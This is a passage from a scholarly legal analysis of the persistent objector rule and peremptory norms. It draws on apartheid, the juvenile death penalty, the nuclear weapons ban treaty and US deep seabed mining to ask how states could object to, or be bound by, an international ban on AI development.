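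Governments were more favourable to the rule than the sceptics on the Commission were. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) collects twelve written submissions on behalf of sixteen states. Singapore described the rule as existing law, the Nordic countries welcomed it, and New Zealand supported it while insisting that it could not apply to peremptory norms. Green had given weight to the fact that no government expressed concern about the rule in earlier submissions, but South Korea's comment of January 2018 called the doctrine one of the most controversial in the theory of custom and asked for further review "with great caution". Sixteen states are a small sample, and the others may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the rule.

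Several governments objected to the burden the text placed on objectors. The Netherlands argued that a state need not keep objecting once the custom has formed. It said that a state that had made its refusal clear in time should lose the exemption only if it later acted or spoke in support of the rule. Israel wanted one clear objection to be enough and any withdrawal to be express, because a government may stay silent for reasons unrelated to law. China took a similar view of repetition and asked the Commission to consider whether a state had been in a position to object. The United States thought a state would rarely, if ever, need to object at a particular conference.

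The Commission nonetheless kept the requirement of continued objection. If a state loudly opposed an AI ban while it was forming and then stopped objecting because of the Dutch argument, it would be relying on a position that the Commission had heard but did not adopt.

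## South Africa, the juvenile death penalty and norms no state may opt out of

An objector that met all these requirements would still lose its exemption if the rule it opposed became a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), from which no departure is allowed. Conclusion 14 of the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) settles a question the 2018 text had left open by stating that the persistent objector rule does not apply to such norms. Two governments had already run into this limit, South Africa over apartheid and the United States over executing people for crimes they committed as minors. In both cases, the objection may have failed for other reasons.

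### Apartheid

South Africa's government built the apartheid system from 1948, and for decades it told other states that this was a domestic matter. In the 1960s Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's rule over South West Africa (now Namibia) at the ICJ. South Africa's lawyers denied that any general norm against racial discrimination existed. The court dismissed the case in 1966 because the two claimants had no legal right of their own at stake, so it did not rule on whether the norm existed or whether South Africa could be exempt from it.

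Other governments did not treat South Africa's objection as an exemption. The UN General Assembly condemned apartheid year after year, and in 1977 the Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo.

It is harder to show that South Africa's objection failed because the norm was peremptory. South Africa was a founding member of the UN, whose Charter commits members to promote human rights without distinction as to race. Persistent objection can free a state from a customary rule but not from a treaty it has joined. In 1971, when the ICJ condemned South Africa's racial policies in Namibia, it relied on the Charter and did not need a peremptory norm. A state outside an AI treaty might have no comparable treaty duty, which weakens apartheid as a precedent for AI.

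A South African court was more receptive to objection in *S v Petane*, reported in 1988. The defendant, a member of the African National Congress's armed wing, was on trial in Cape Town for terrorism. He claimed prisoner-of-war status under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which treats armed struggles against "racist regimes" as international conflicts. South Africa had not joined the Protocol, so he had to argue that this provision had become customary law. The judge found that it had not. He also discussed persistent objection, and Green counts the judgment among the national decisions that endorse the rule.

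*Petane* is weak authority, because it came from a court of the objecting state and the judge had already found that there was no customary rule. But it contrasts usefully with apartheid. A state may in principle persistently object to a rule about who qualifies as a prisoner of war in a liberation struggle, because that is a question of ordinary humanitarian law. The same government's objection to the ban on apartheid won no such recognition. The International Law Commission records that South Africa, by then a democracy, accepted this limit at the UN in 2016, when its delegation agreed that "there could be no objection to jus cogens norms".

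### Domingues v. United States

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report Nº 62/02* (2002) concerns Michael Domingues, who received two death sentences for two murders he committed in Nevada in 1993, when he was 16. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids death sentences for crimes committed under the age of 18, but when the United States joined in 1992, it entered a reservation keeping the right to impose them. The Nevada Supreme Court relied on that reservation. When Domingues appealed to the US Supreme Court, the federal government urged it not to hear the case, arguing in part that the United States had maintained a "persistent objection to the asserted legal obligation". The Court declined to hear the case in November 1999, without discussion.

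His case then went to the Inter-American Commission, which examines human rights complaints against members of the Organization of American States. In 1987, the Commission had decided the case of James Terry Roach and Jay Pinkerton, whom South Carolina and Texas had executed for crimes committed at 17. It found that a peremptory norm already prohibited executing children, but that states had not yet agreed that childhood lasted until 18. In 2002 it had to decide whether states had since agreed on that age.

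The evidence had changed a good deal by 2001. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which bars the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, had 191 parties, and only the United States and Somalia had not joined. The Covenant had 147 parties, and eleven European governments had objected to the American reservation to it as invalid. Seven countries had executed juvenile offenders since 1990. One study counted 25 such executions, 14 of them in the United States.

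The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded that a customary rule now prohibited executing people for crimes they committed before turning 18, and that the rule was peremptory. It accepted that an ordinary customary rule does not bind a persistent objector, but reasoned that peremptory norms bind every state "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence" because they rest on values held by the whole international community. It also doubted that the United States had objected consistently. Federal law set 18 as the minimum age for federal capital crimes, and the United States had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects offenders under 18 in occupied territory, without a reservation on that point. The United States might therefore have lost even if the rule had been ordinary custom.

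The US government answered only after the preliminary findings were complete. It argued that states might spare young offenders out of courtesy, fairness or morality rather than legal duty, repeating the *Lotus* argument. It pointed out that 51 states had dissociated themselves from a 1998 UN resolution cited by the Inter-American Commission. That resolution concerned the death penalty in general, so these states were not necessarily defending the execution of minors. The government also claimed that its treaty reservations, court briefs and public statements exempted it. Finally, it argued that a peremptory norm could not plausibly have appeared within 15 years of a finding that there was not even a customary one.

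The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights replied to this last point that the norm against executing children was older, and that only the age limit had developed. It answered the point about legal duty by noting that states had amended their criminal laws to comply with the treaties, and said it was hard to imagine better evidence of what they thought the law required. It added that a peremptory norm may not always need separate proof of *opinio juris*.

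The Inter-American Commission's reasoning is weakest where it moves from custom to peremptory status. The Commission relied on treaties that list the ban among the protections a government may not suspend in an emergency. But whether a government may suspend a protection in an emergency is a different question from whether states could ever agree to set the rule aside. The Commission's report was not a court judgment, and the United States did not follow its recommendations. The report is still the clearest decision by an international body that persistent objection fails against a peremptory norm.

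In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed under 18. The majority cited foreign and international opinion as confirmation, but it based the decision on the American ban on cruel and unusual punishment and did not hold that international law bound the United States. *Roper* therefore left open whether the country had ever been exempt from any international rule against these executions. But it ended them, which left the government little reason to keep objecting. Judges in a state that rejected an AI treaty could similarly stop a programme that its diplomats had spent years defending.

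### How a norm becomes peremptory

States can agree between themselves to depart from most rules of international law. Two neighbours may draw their sea boundary wherever they both like, even if customary law would put it elsewhere, but they cannot make a valid treaty to commit genocide. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded. Most states and courts now also use the article's definition of such norms outside treaty law.

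The International Law Commission draws two criteria from that definition. The norm must belong to general international law, which usually means that it is already custom. The international community of states as a whole must also accept that states may not derogate from it and that only another peremptory norm can modify it. This acceptance is separate from *opinio juris*. A government that says "international law forbids this" has given evidence of custom but has not said that the rule allows no exceptions.

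Only the acceptance of states counts. The views of international organizations, campaigners and experts may help in assessing what states think, but they cannot replace states' acceptance. The Commission's 1966 draft did not mention acceptance, and governments added the requirement at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention. The chairman of the drafting committee there explained that "as a whole" did not mean that every state had to accept a norm, and that a very large majority would be enough. Conclusion 7 of the 2022 text requires a "very large and representative majority", drawn from different regions, legal systems and cultures. An American appeals court applied a similar idea when it refused to treat a ban on the death penalty as peremptory, because only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished the punishment.

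The ICJ's finding that the ban on torture is peremptory suggests what evidence satisfies judges. The Court cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Geneva Conventions, the Covenant and a 1975 General Assembly resolution. It noted that almost all states had written the ban into domestic law, and that governments regularly denounced acts of torture.

### Whether a few objectors can prevent it

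The International Law Commission reasons that a few persistent objectors do not stop a customary rule from becoming peremptory, since they do not stop it from forming. If the rule does become peremptory, their exemption "falls away". A state could therefore lawfully hold the status of persistent objector for decades and then lose it, even if it never stopped objecting.

In 1817, as Aviv Yeini recounts, the English judge Sir William Scott held that international law did not oblige France to prohibit the slave trade, because France had "rejected any such prohibition". The prohibition of slavery is now on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, and no government could escape it by objecting.

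The Commission accepts that persistent objections from several states might be too few to stop a rule from becoming custom but still enough to keep it from becoming peremptory, because they may show that the rule lacks the required "very large and representative" majority of states. The Commission doesn't say how many objections this would take. A holdout that feared losing its exemption would therefore gain more from persuading a dozen governments in different regions to object than from repeating its own objection.

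If the only objectors to an AI ban were the two or three states with the largest AI industries, they would have no veto, under the Commission's text, over whether the ban became a norm no state may opt out of. The Commission measures representativeness by region, legal system and culture, not by how much each state has at stake. These states would have a better chance of preventing the ban from becoming custom in the first place, because a court deciding that question would have to consider the practice of specially affected states.

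According to Aviv Yeini, Green says the majority view is that peremptory norms override persistent objection. A sound argument for this view is that if two states cannot set a norm aside by agreement, it would be odd to let one of them do so alone. A strict believer in consent could answer that an objecting state never agreed to the norm or to its special rank, but the same argument would have excused apartheid, a result few governments want to defend. Chile, Mexico, El Salvador and Slovenia were among the states that told the UN that persistent objection should not apply to peremptory norms.

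### How governments received the 2022 text

Tladi (2024), who led the Commission's work on the subject, describes how governments reacted in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms*. Most welcomed the result. The United States and Israel were the strongest critics, though both broadly accepted the criteria for identifying a peremptory norm. Dissatisfied governments objected mainly to Conclusion 2, under which peremptory norms "reflect and protect fundamental values", to the commentary's statement that a Security Council decision conflicting with a peremptory norm would create no obligations, and to the annex, which lists eight norms the Commission had previously called peremptory.

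The annex caused the most trouble, mainly because it includes the right of self-determination. In 2022 Australia proposed a compromise resolution that did not mention the annex, and the United States and the United Kingdom came to support it. China, Morocco, Cameroon and Russia then blocked it, the first three because of the annex. Tladi observes that each of the four faced accusations of breaching norms listed there. He argues that their opposition could not strip self-determination of its status, since removing an established norm would itself take a very large majority. He is defending his own project, but he is right that four states fall far short of such a majority.

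A year later, on 7 December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023) without a vote. The resolution "takes note" of the conclusions and of the range of comments governments had made on them. It does not annex the conclusions or commend them to states, although the Commission had asked for both. In the United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations' *Explanation of Position* (2023), the British delegate called the topic "so divisive".

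Four states could block the 2022 resolution because the Assembly's legal committee works by consensus. The United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session* reports that El Salvador, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica, complained that the tradition often serves to block proposals. A state that rejects an AI ban could use the same practice to keep the committee from endorsing the ban as peremptory. The ban's supporters would then lose some evidence of its peremptory status, but they could still collect statements, laws and treaty commitments from other states.

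### Whether a ban on AI development could become peremptory

Whether a norm on AI could be peremptory can only be inferred from these criteria. The annex lists the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. Most of these norms forbid grave wrongs against people, of kinds that states knew from long experience. None forbids developing a technology because of what it might later do, so a ban on building a certain kind of AI system would be a new type of peremptory norm.

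That does not rule it out, because the International Law Commission describes the list as non-exhaustive and admits that it did not apply its own criteria when compiling it. Existing norms already cover some uses of AI. A government that used an AI system to commit genocide could not defend itself by saying it had always objected to AI regulation. But a ban on using AI this way does not cover the research that makes it possible.

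Supporters of a development ban would first have to prove that it was custom, which is difficult when the custom is based on a treaty. They would then need evidence that states regarded the ban as absolute, and no single kind of evidence would be conclusive. Governments from every region would have to say that no state may license the forbidden work and that no group of states may agree to allow it among themselves. Criminal laws against the work in nearly every country would help, as they did for torture, and so would protests that called a violation a breach of a peremptory norm. A UN resolution with that wording would also count, but its weight would depend on the votes, the abstentions and governments' explanations of them.

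Whether a ban on AI development could become peremptory would depend heavily on its form. Many AI agreements would include exceptions for approved research or national security, or a limit on computing power that a committee could raise. Others would suspend development only until scientists had shown that it could proceed safely. Such provisions may be sensible, but they are evidence against peremptory status because they let states relax the rule by ordinary agreement. A permanent ban on a narrow class of systems would be a better candidate. A withdrawal clause would not rule out peremptory status, since the Genocide Convention has one and the prohibition of genocide is peremptory.

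*Domingues* suggests another way to bind objectors. If states first accepted a general peremptory norm, for instance against knowingly building a system that nobody can control, they could settle its technical limits later, much as they settled on 18 as the age limit. A state that objected to the later limit would be told that it was bound anyway, as the Inter-American Commission told the United States in 2002. But the Commission could cite treaties, joined by nearly every state, that stated the age. A disputed measure of AI capability would need comparable support.

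Advocates of a ban might reply that a threat to human survival is more serious than much of what the law already treats as peremptory. Ramcharan argues similarly about climate change, environmental destruction and mass violations of human rights in *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, and calls for "instant jus cogens". Armenia also opposed the Commission's reliance on state practice, arguing that such norms are founded on moral law. On either view, a grave enough danger from AI might make a ban peremptory before most governments had accepted it.

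According to the International Law Commission, evidence that a norm protects fundamental values may support a claim to peremptory status, but it cannot replace acceptance by states. A warning signed by every leading AI researcher would show that the danger was serious and might persuade governments to act, but it would not count as acceptance by any government. By the same reasoning, if a very large and representative majority of states accepted an absolute ban, a holdout state could not escape it by showing that the danger was exaggerated.

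Peremptory status would also affect other states. A treaty in which a chip-producing country promised to equip the forbidden project would be void. Under Conclusion 19, states would have to cooperate by lawful means to end a serious breach and could not assist in maintaining the situation it created. Any state could invoke the holdout's responsibility, even if the project had not injured it. The ICJ would still have no jurisdiction over the holdout without its consent. Other states still could not attack the holdout's laboratories, because the prohibition of aggression is also peremptory.

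## Nuclear-armed states and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

The states that oppose a ban on nuclear weapons include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, four other nuclear-armed states, and some thirty allies that rely on American weapons for their defence. By contrast, South Africa defended apartheid with almost no support, and by 2002 the United States was nearly alone in defending the execution of juvenile offenders. With so many states opposed to a nuclear ban, a customary rule may never form, and then none of them would need an exemption. The nuclear-armed states have made statements that could support either the argument that no rule exists or the argument that they are exempt from it, and commentators sometimes confuse the two.

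### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries great weight. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no "comprehensive and universal prohibition" of such threat or use in custom or treaties. They agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorized it.

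Treaties already restricted the acquisition, testing and deployment of nuclear weapons, and the states of Latin America and the South Pacific had declared their regions nuclear-free. The judges thought these treaties might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

To show that customary law prohibited nuclear weapons, the governments that considered them illegal pointed out that nobody had used one in war since 1945. They argued that the nuclear powers had held back out of a sense of legal duty. The nuclear powers replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that the occasion had fortunately never arisen. Their best evidence was deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. They had spent decades preparing to use the weapons and telling their enemies so, which makes it hard to argue that they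 thought every use illegal.

The Court declined to rule on nuclear deterrence, but noted that a number of states had practised it for most of the Cold War and still did. States were "profoundly divided" over whether fifty years of not using nuclear weapons reflected a legal duty, so the judges could not find *opinio juris*.

The General Assembly first declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in 1961, by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. It repeated the declaration many times, usually by large majorities. The International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, but found that these fell short because many states had voted against several of them or abstained. The judges also noted that the 1961 resolution derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general principles of the laws of war, and reasoned that the Assembly could have cited a specific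 customary ban if one had existed. They took later resolutions calling for a convention against the use of nuclear weapons as a sign that many states wanted a ban. They described a tension between "nascent *opinio juris*" and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

Supporters of an AI ban could face the same difficulty. A UN resolution urging states to negotiate a prohibition may help bring one about, but a holdout would cite it as evidence that its sponsors knew no prohibition existed yet.

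The nuclear powers won only in part at the International Court of Justice in 1996. The judges split seven to seven on the last main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would usually violate the general laws of war, but that it could not say whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. A state can therefore defeat a specific ban and still be bound by older, more general rules.

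*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* objects to the Court's refusal to decide the extreme case. Schwebel, the American judge, thought that fifty years of state practice supported the legality of using nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. He distinguished the nuclear powers from a lone persistent objector of minor importance, because they were five major powers backed by many allies. In his view, their practice was part of the evidence of what the general law was, so they did not need to ask for an exception to it.

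### The treaty of 2017

Governments that wanted to ban nuclear weapons negotiated a treaty in New York between March and July 2017, while all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. As the American Society of International Law reported, the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, having insisted on a vote when others wanted to adopt the text by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, the Dutch delegates said that the treaty conflicted with their NATO obligations, contained unverifiable provisions, and might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Singapore abstained because the conference had not accepted provisions it wanted.

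The treaty, which entered into force in 2021, prohibits developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Well under half of the world's states are parties, many fewer than the 122 that voted for the text. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan as absent from the treaty.

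Membership on this scale falls short of the very widespread and representative participation that the ICJ described in *North Sea*. The conduct of states without nuclear weapons adds little evidence of custom, because nearly all of them had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Their abstention complies with that treaty, so it cannot show that they think custom also requires it. This is the Baxter paradox, except that the existing obligation comes from a second treaty. An AI ban that followed an earlier non-proliferation agreement would have the same problem.

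The treaty's text gives mixed evidence of *opinio juris*. In the preamble, the parties state that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the law of armed conflict, a claim about existing law that goes further than the ICJ did in 1996. But the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, notes that Article 12 obliges members to encourage other states to join. Members would have less reason to do this if they already believed that the whole ban bound every state, though they might still want outsiders to accept the treaty's reporting and disarmament procedures. The case for custom is therefore stronger for the ban on use than for the bans on development and possession, which are more similar to a ban on AI development.

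Graham (2022), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, asks whether something can be illegal for some states and not for others. Under treaty law it can. Under customary law, it can only through a regional or local custom or the persistent objector rule.

### How the three Western powers worded their objection

On the day of the vote, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in a joint statement that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty, and that their legal obligations would therefore not change. They added that they would not accept any claim that the treaty "reflects or in any way contributes to the development of" customary international law (both passages quoted in Rietiker, 2017, *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or "Much Ado About Nothing"?*).

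The sentence on custom is carefully drafted and closes the gap that a bare refusal to join would have left. With "reflects", the three governments reject the argument that the treaty codified an existing rule or crystallized an emerging one, and with "in any way contributes to the development", they reject the argument that it will generate a rule later. They also spoke publicly and immediately, before anybody could plausibly say that the treaty had produced a rule, so their objection easily meets the International Law Commission's criteria on openness and timing.

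The 2017 statement is less complete as a claim to exemption. The three governments denied that the treaty had any effect on custom, but did not say whether they would be bound if it did. A tribunal would probably treat the sentence about unchanged obligations as a refusal to be bound in any event. The American brief in the Agent Orange litigation was safer, because it both denied the rule and claimed an exemption from it. The 2017 statement also refers only to "this treaty", so someone who argued that a customary ban arose from General Assembly resolutions or national laws could say that the three governments had not objected to that ban.

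A government that adapted this wording for AI could deal with both gaps in one sentence: "We do not accept that customary law, from whatever source, prohibits this activity, and if such a rule emerges it will not bind us."

The British government's own version, *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, published the next day, was broader. It rejected any argument that the treaty could develop custom "binding on the UK or on other non-parties". Because no state can claim an exemption on behalf of others, the reference to other non-parties makes sense only as an argument that no general rule was forming.

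Rietiker suggests that the three powers were trying to prevent a customary rule from forming by acting as persistent objectors. He then points out that a persistent objector can exempt itself from a rule but cannot stop the rule from forming, and concludes that their statement has limited legal effect. He is right about what a persistent objector can do, but the statement is also evidence of whether states generally accept the ban, even if the three powers never qualify for an exemption.

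### The record from 2017 to 2026

The other nuclear powers soon took similar positions. In October 2018 China and Russia joined the three Western powers in the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government. The five governments denied that the ban treaty would bind them, contributed to custom, or set "any new standards or norms". That same month, according to the United Nations, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the treaty created no obligations for it and in no way contributed to custom. Pakistan had said much the same in 2017. North Korea, by contrast, had voted in that committee in October 2016 for the resolution that launched the treaty negotiations.

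NATO's council adopted almost the same wording in 2017 and repeated it in 2020. The London policy institute Chatham House notes that the council's statements rarely go into such detail on international law, and takes this as a sign of how much the question worried the allies. It advises them to repeat the statements from time to time, especially around meetings of the treaty's members.

The three Western powers have kept up their objection. On 31 October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a French diplomat spoke for all three about four draft resolutions that referred to the ban treaty. The resolutions did not claim to declare custom, but the diplomat said that the treaty did not change the three countries' obligations and that they "do not accept any argument" that it reflects or contributes to custom. In 2017 they had written that they "would not accept" such a claim, so what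 was a warning about future arguments is now a present rejection. The requirement of persistence calls for a disclaimer like this whenever a text mentions the treaty.

In December 2026 the treaty's members ended their first review conference in New York. According to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they condemned the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and called on all non-member states to join. The nuclear-armed states were absent. Their position was so well known that silence about one conference would be unlikely to count as abandoning it. A government that followed Chatham House's advice would still restate its position in the next UN debate.

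The nuclear-armed states' record of consistent objection is less clear. At the Bali summit in November 2022, the G20 governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Russia and India, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". A supporter of the ban could quote this as an admission that any use is illegal. The nuclear powers could answer that "inadmissible" does not mean "unlawful", that they were thinking of Russian threats over Ukraine, and that none of them gave up deterrence. That answer is probably good enough, especially as the declaration did not mention possession. But an objector can still have to explain a statement that its own leader approved for other reasons.

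### Which states are specially affected

In *North Sea*, the ICJ held that the practice behind a new customary rule must include that of states whose interests are specially affected. If the nuclear-armed states fall into that group, their opposition could prevent a customary ban on nuclear weapons from forming. The United States argued before the Court in 1995 that no custom on nuclear weapons could arise over the objection of the nuclear powers, because they would be the most affected. The Court did not take up this argument. It found that states in general were too divided for a customary ban to exist, and did not give some states' views more weight because their interests were more affected.

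Chatham House sees a strong case for counting both the nuclear-armed states and their allies as specially affected, because a ban would require them to abandon the basis of their defence policy, while most other states would give up nothing. Rietiker finds this too simple. He thinks states without nuclear weapons also have a particular interest in a ban, because their populations have lived under the threat of these weapons for decades. Judge Shahabuddeen, dissenting in 1996, argued that the test for a weapon capable of destroying humanity should be the consequences of its use rather than who owns it, which would make all states equally affected.

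Some of these writers measure how the rule affects states that possess nuclear weapons, while others measure how the weapons affect potential victims. The International Law Commission's 2018 commentary allows for both approaches, since it refers to states "particularly involved in the relevant activity" or most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule. Its example is foreign investment, where the relevant practice includes that of the countries that export capital and the countries that receive it. By analogy, a court would consider the practice of states that own nuclear weapons and of states where they have exploded or might explode.

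Victims of nuclear weapons disagree about the treaty, so counting them would not settle the matter in favour of a ban. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its weapons, has joined the treaty, but Japan, the only country to suffer nuclear attack, has not. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father lost his sight as a result of British tests in South Australia, spoke in support of the treaty. Australia remains outside it, however, and Australia's position, not hers, counts in the formation of custom.

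The most contentious point is whether specially affected states have a veto. The Commission calls their participation an "indispensable factor" in assessing whether a practice is general, but adds that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's relative power. It says this in the commentary. The text of Conclusion 8 does not mention specially affected states, although the United States and Israel wanted it to. In a 2018 study, the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that the United States has used the idea to claim a privileged role for powerful states. He argues that nothing in the idea itself prevents poorer and weaker states from being specially affected.

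The Commission's caveat about power has limited effect. Only a rich or determined state can build nuclear weapons, so a test based on involvement in the activity will favour such states even if power is officially irrelevant. The test would also make some rules impossible if it required the consent of the most involved states. States that traded in slaves had the most at stake in abolition, and if their consent had been essential, no custom against the slave trade could have formed while they resisted. It is more sensible to treat the practice of the most involved states as important evidence, whose weight depends on how many of them dissent and how many other states agree with them. This fits the view of Panagis and Tzanakopoulos that no single state has a veto, but it would still allow all nine nuclear-armed states, acting with their allies, to prevent a rule.

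A state that rejected a ban on AI development would claim to be specially affected because its companies were developing AI. Under the Commission's wording it would have a good argument, as would countries that make the chips or host the data centres. Other governments could answer, as Shahabuddeen did about nuclear weapons, that a system dangerous enough to justify a ban threatens everyone. If a court accepted that answer, it would have to consider the practice of more states, but the developer states' dissent would still be part of the evidence. Two or three developer states opposed by the rest of the world would be in a much weaker position than the nuclear-armed states, which have the support of some thirty allies.

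### Why blocking a rule is better than being exempt from it

The nuclear-armed states and their allies have so far helped to prevent a customary rule against nuclear weapons. Chatham House thinks the treaty probably could not contribute to such a rule under current law. A Turkish study, *Nükleer Silahların Yasaklanması Antlaşması ve Uluslararası Hukuk*, finds that the treaty's prohibitions have not become custom, mainly because the nuclear-armed states and their allies do not follow them. Their statements since 2017 are probably the smaller part of the explanation. They had already possessed the weapons and planned to use them for decades, and the treaty's modest membership might have been too small to create a customary rule anyway.

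No court has had to decide whether any of these states would be exempt if a rule did form, so the answer is unknown. The ICJ could have addressed a related question in three cases that the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its bombs, brought against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom in 2014. India and Pakistan are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that custom obliged them to negotiate on disarmament. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they began. Buda (2022) describes the Court's case law on nuclear weapons as "judicial avoidance".

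A government would usually do better to stop the rule from forming than to seek an exemption as a persistent objector. It would then not have to maintain or prove a record of objection, and it would have no exemption to lose if the rule became peremptory. A careless statement by one administration would add to the evidence for a rule but would not bind its successors.

An exemption also covers only the state that holds it. If a ban on nuclear weapons became customary law and only the United States had properly objected, it could keep its arsenal, but Germany and Belgium would be breaking the law by hosting American bombs. NATO's collective statements guard against this. Similarly, if only one state were exempt from an AI ban, it could have trouble getting chips, electricity or data centres from foreign suppliers, whose governments would be bound by the ban.

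In one respect, an exemption looks more attractive to a state than blocking a rule, because the rule would still restrain everyone else. The five nuclear powers recognized in the Non-Proliferation Treaty already have something like this, since the treaty allows them weapons that it forbids to other members. But they negotiated for it, and the other members received promises about disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology in return. A state that hoped to gain the same advantage in AI through the persistent objector rule would have to expect its main rivals to object too.

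A state cannot block a rule alone. It needs other states to dissent too, and their governments may change their minds, be voted out of office or accept a bargain. A persistent objector's exemption does not depend on other states' dissent, but the state has to claim it before the rule forms. Chatham House describes NATO's statements as an effective strategy for both blocking a rule and securing an exemption. Pursuing both is prudent because a state that argues only that no rule exists may find out it was wrong when it is too late to object.

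## The United States and the deep seabed mining regime

The United States has almost no allies who share its objection to the deep seabed mining regime, far fewer than the thirty or so who side with the nuclear-armed states against a ban on nuclear weapons. It remains outside a treaty regime with more than 170 members, and in 2025 it began preparing to license mining that the regime forbids. Of all the disputes over holdout states, this one probably most closely resembles the case of a state that refuses an AI treaty and continues the work the treaty restricts.

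### The common heritage regime

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the Pacific floor between Mexico and Hawaii, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The zone is part of "the Area", the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the Area and its minerals the common heritage of mankind. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and that members must share the financial benefits of mining fairly, with particular regard to developing countries.

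The International Seabed Authority runs this system. A private company needs a sponsoring member state and a contract with the Authority. The Authority reserves some areas for developing countries and for the Enterprise, its own future mining arm. Article 137(3) bars anyone from acquiring rights to the minerals except under Part XI, and it bars members from recognizing rights claimed in any other way.

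The Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years but has not finished its rules for commercial extraction, and 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale.

### From the 1970 vote to the 1994 agreement

In December 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2749, which declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. The United States voted for it, and its representative explained that a future international regime would work out what the phrase meant. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *May the United States Unilaterally Conduct or Regulate Activities in the Area*, infers that the American government understood the coming regime to be universal. The explanation also supports the opposing argument, since states had yet to negotiate the principle's content and it did not obviously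 forbid anything in the meantime.

Congress took that second view in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* quotes the Act's central passage, which states that in the "legal opinion of the United States" seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies.

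Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with persistent objection. The Act affirms American support for Resolution 2749. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 30, §1402*, it also disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed and directs the Secretary of State to negotiate a treaty that calls the minerals the common heritage of humanity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* that Congress passed the Act expecting the United States to join the Convention eventually.

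The Reagan administration rejected the finished text of the Convention in 1982. The fullest official account of its position is *U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025), a US statement to the Authority's Assembly that quotes the earlier declarations. In 1982 American delegates called the mining regime "purely contractual in character" and said that Article 137 could not prohibit mining by states outside the Convention. They added that their support for General Assembly resolutions was not acquiescence in the common heritage concept "as having any effect on the lawfulness of deep sea-bed mining". In 1983 Reagan announced that he would not sign the Convention, but accepted that its provisions on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, generally confirmed existing law.

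The 1982 objection was very well drafted. It was public, rejected the principle as well as the treaty, and dealt with the embarrassing vote. It was probably also in time, although the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, argued in those years that the common heritage principle was already custom. In 1984 the United States and seven other industrial states (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) concluded a Provisional Understanding to coordinate mining outside the Convention. The Group of 77 called it "wholly illegal", and the president of the conference that had drafted the Convention suggested asking the ICJ to say so. But with eight industrial states acting on the opposite view, it is hard to see how a general ban could already have existed.

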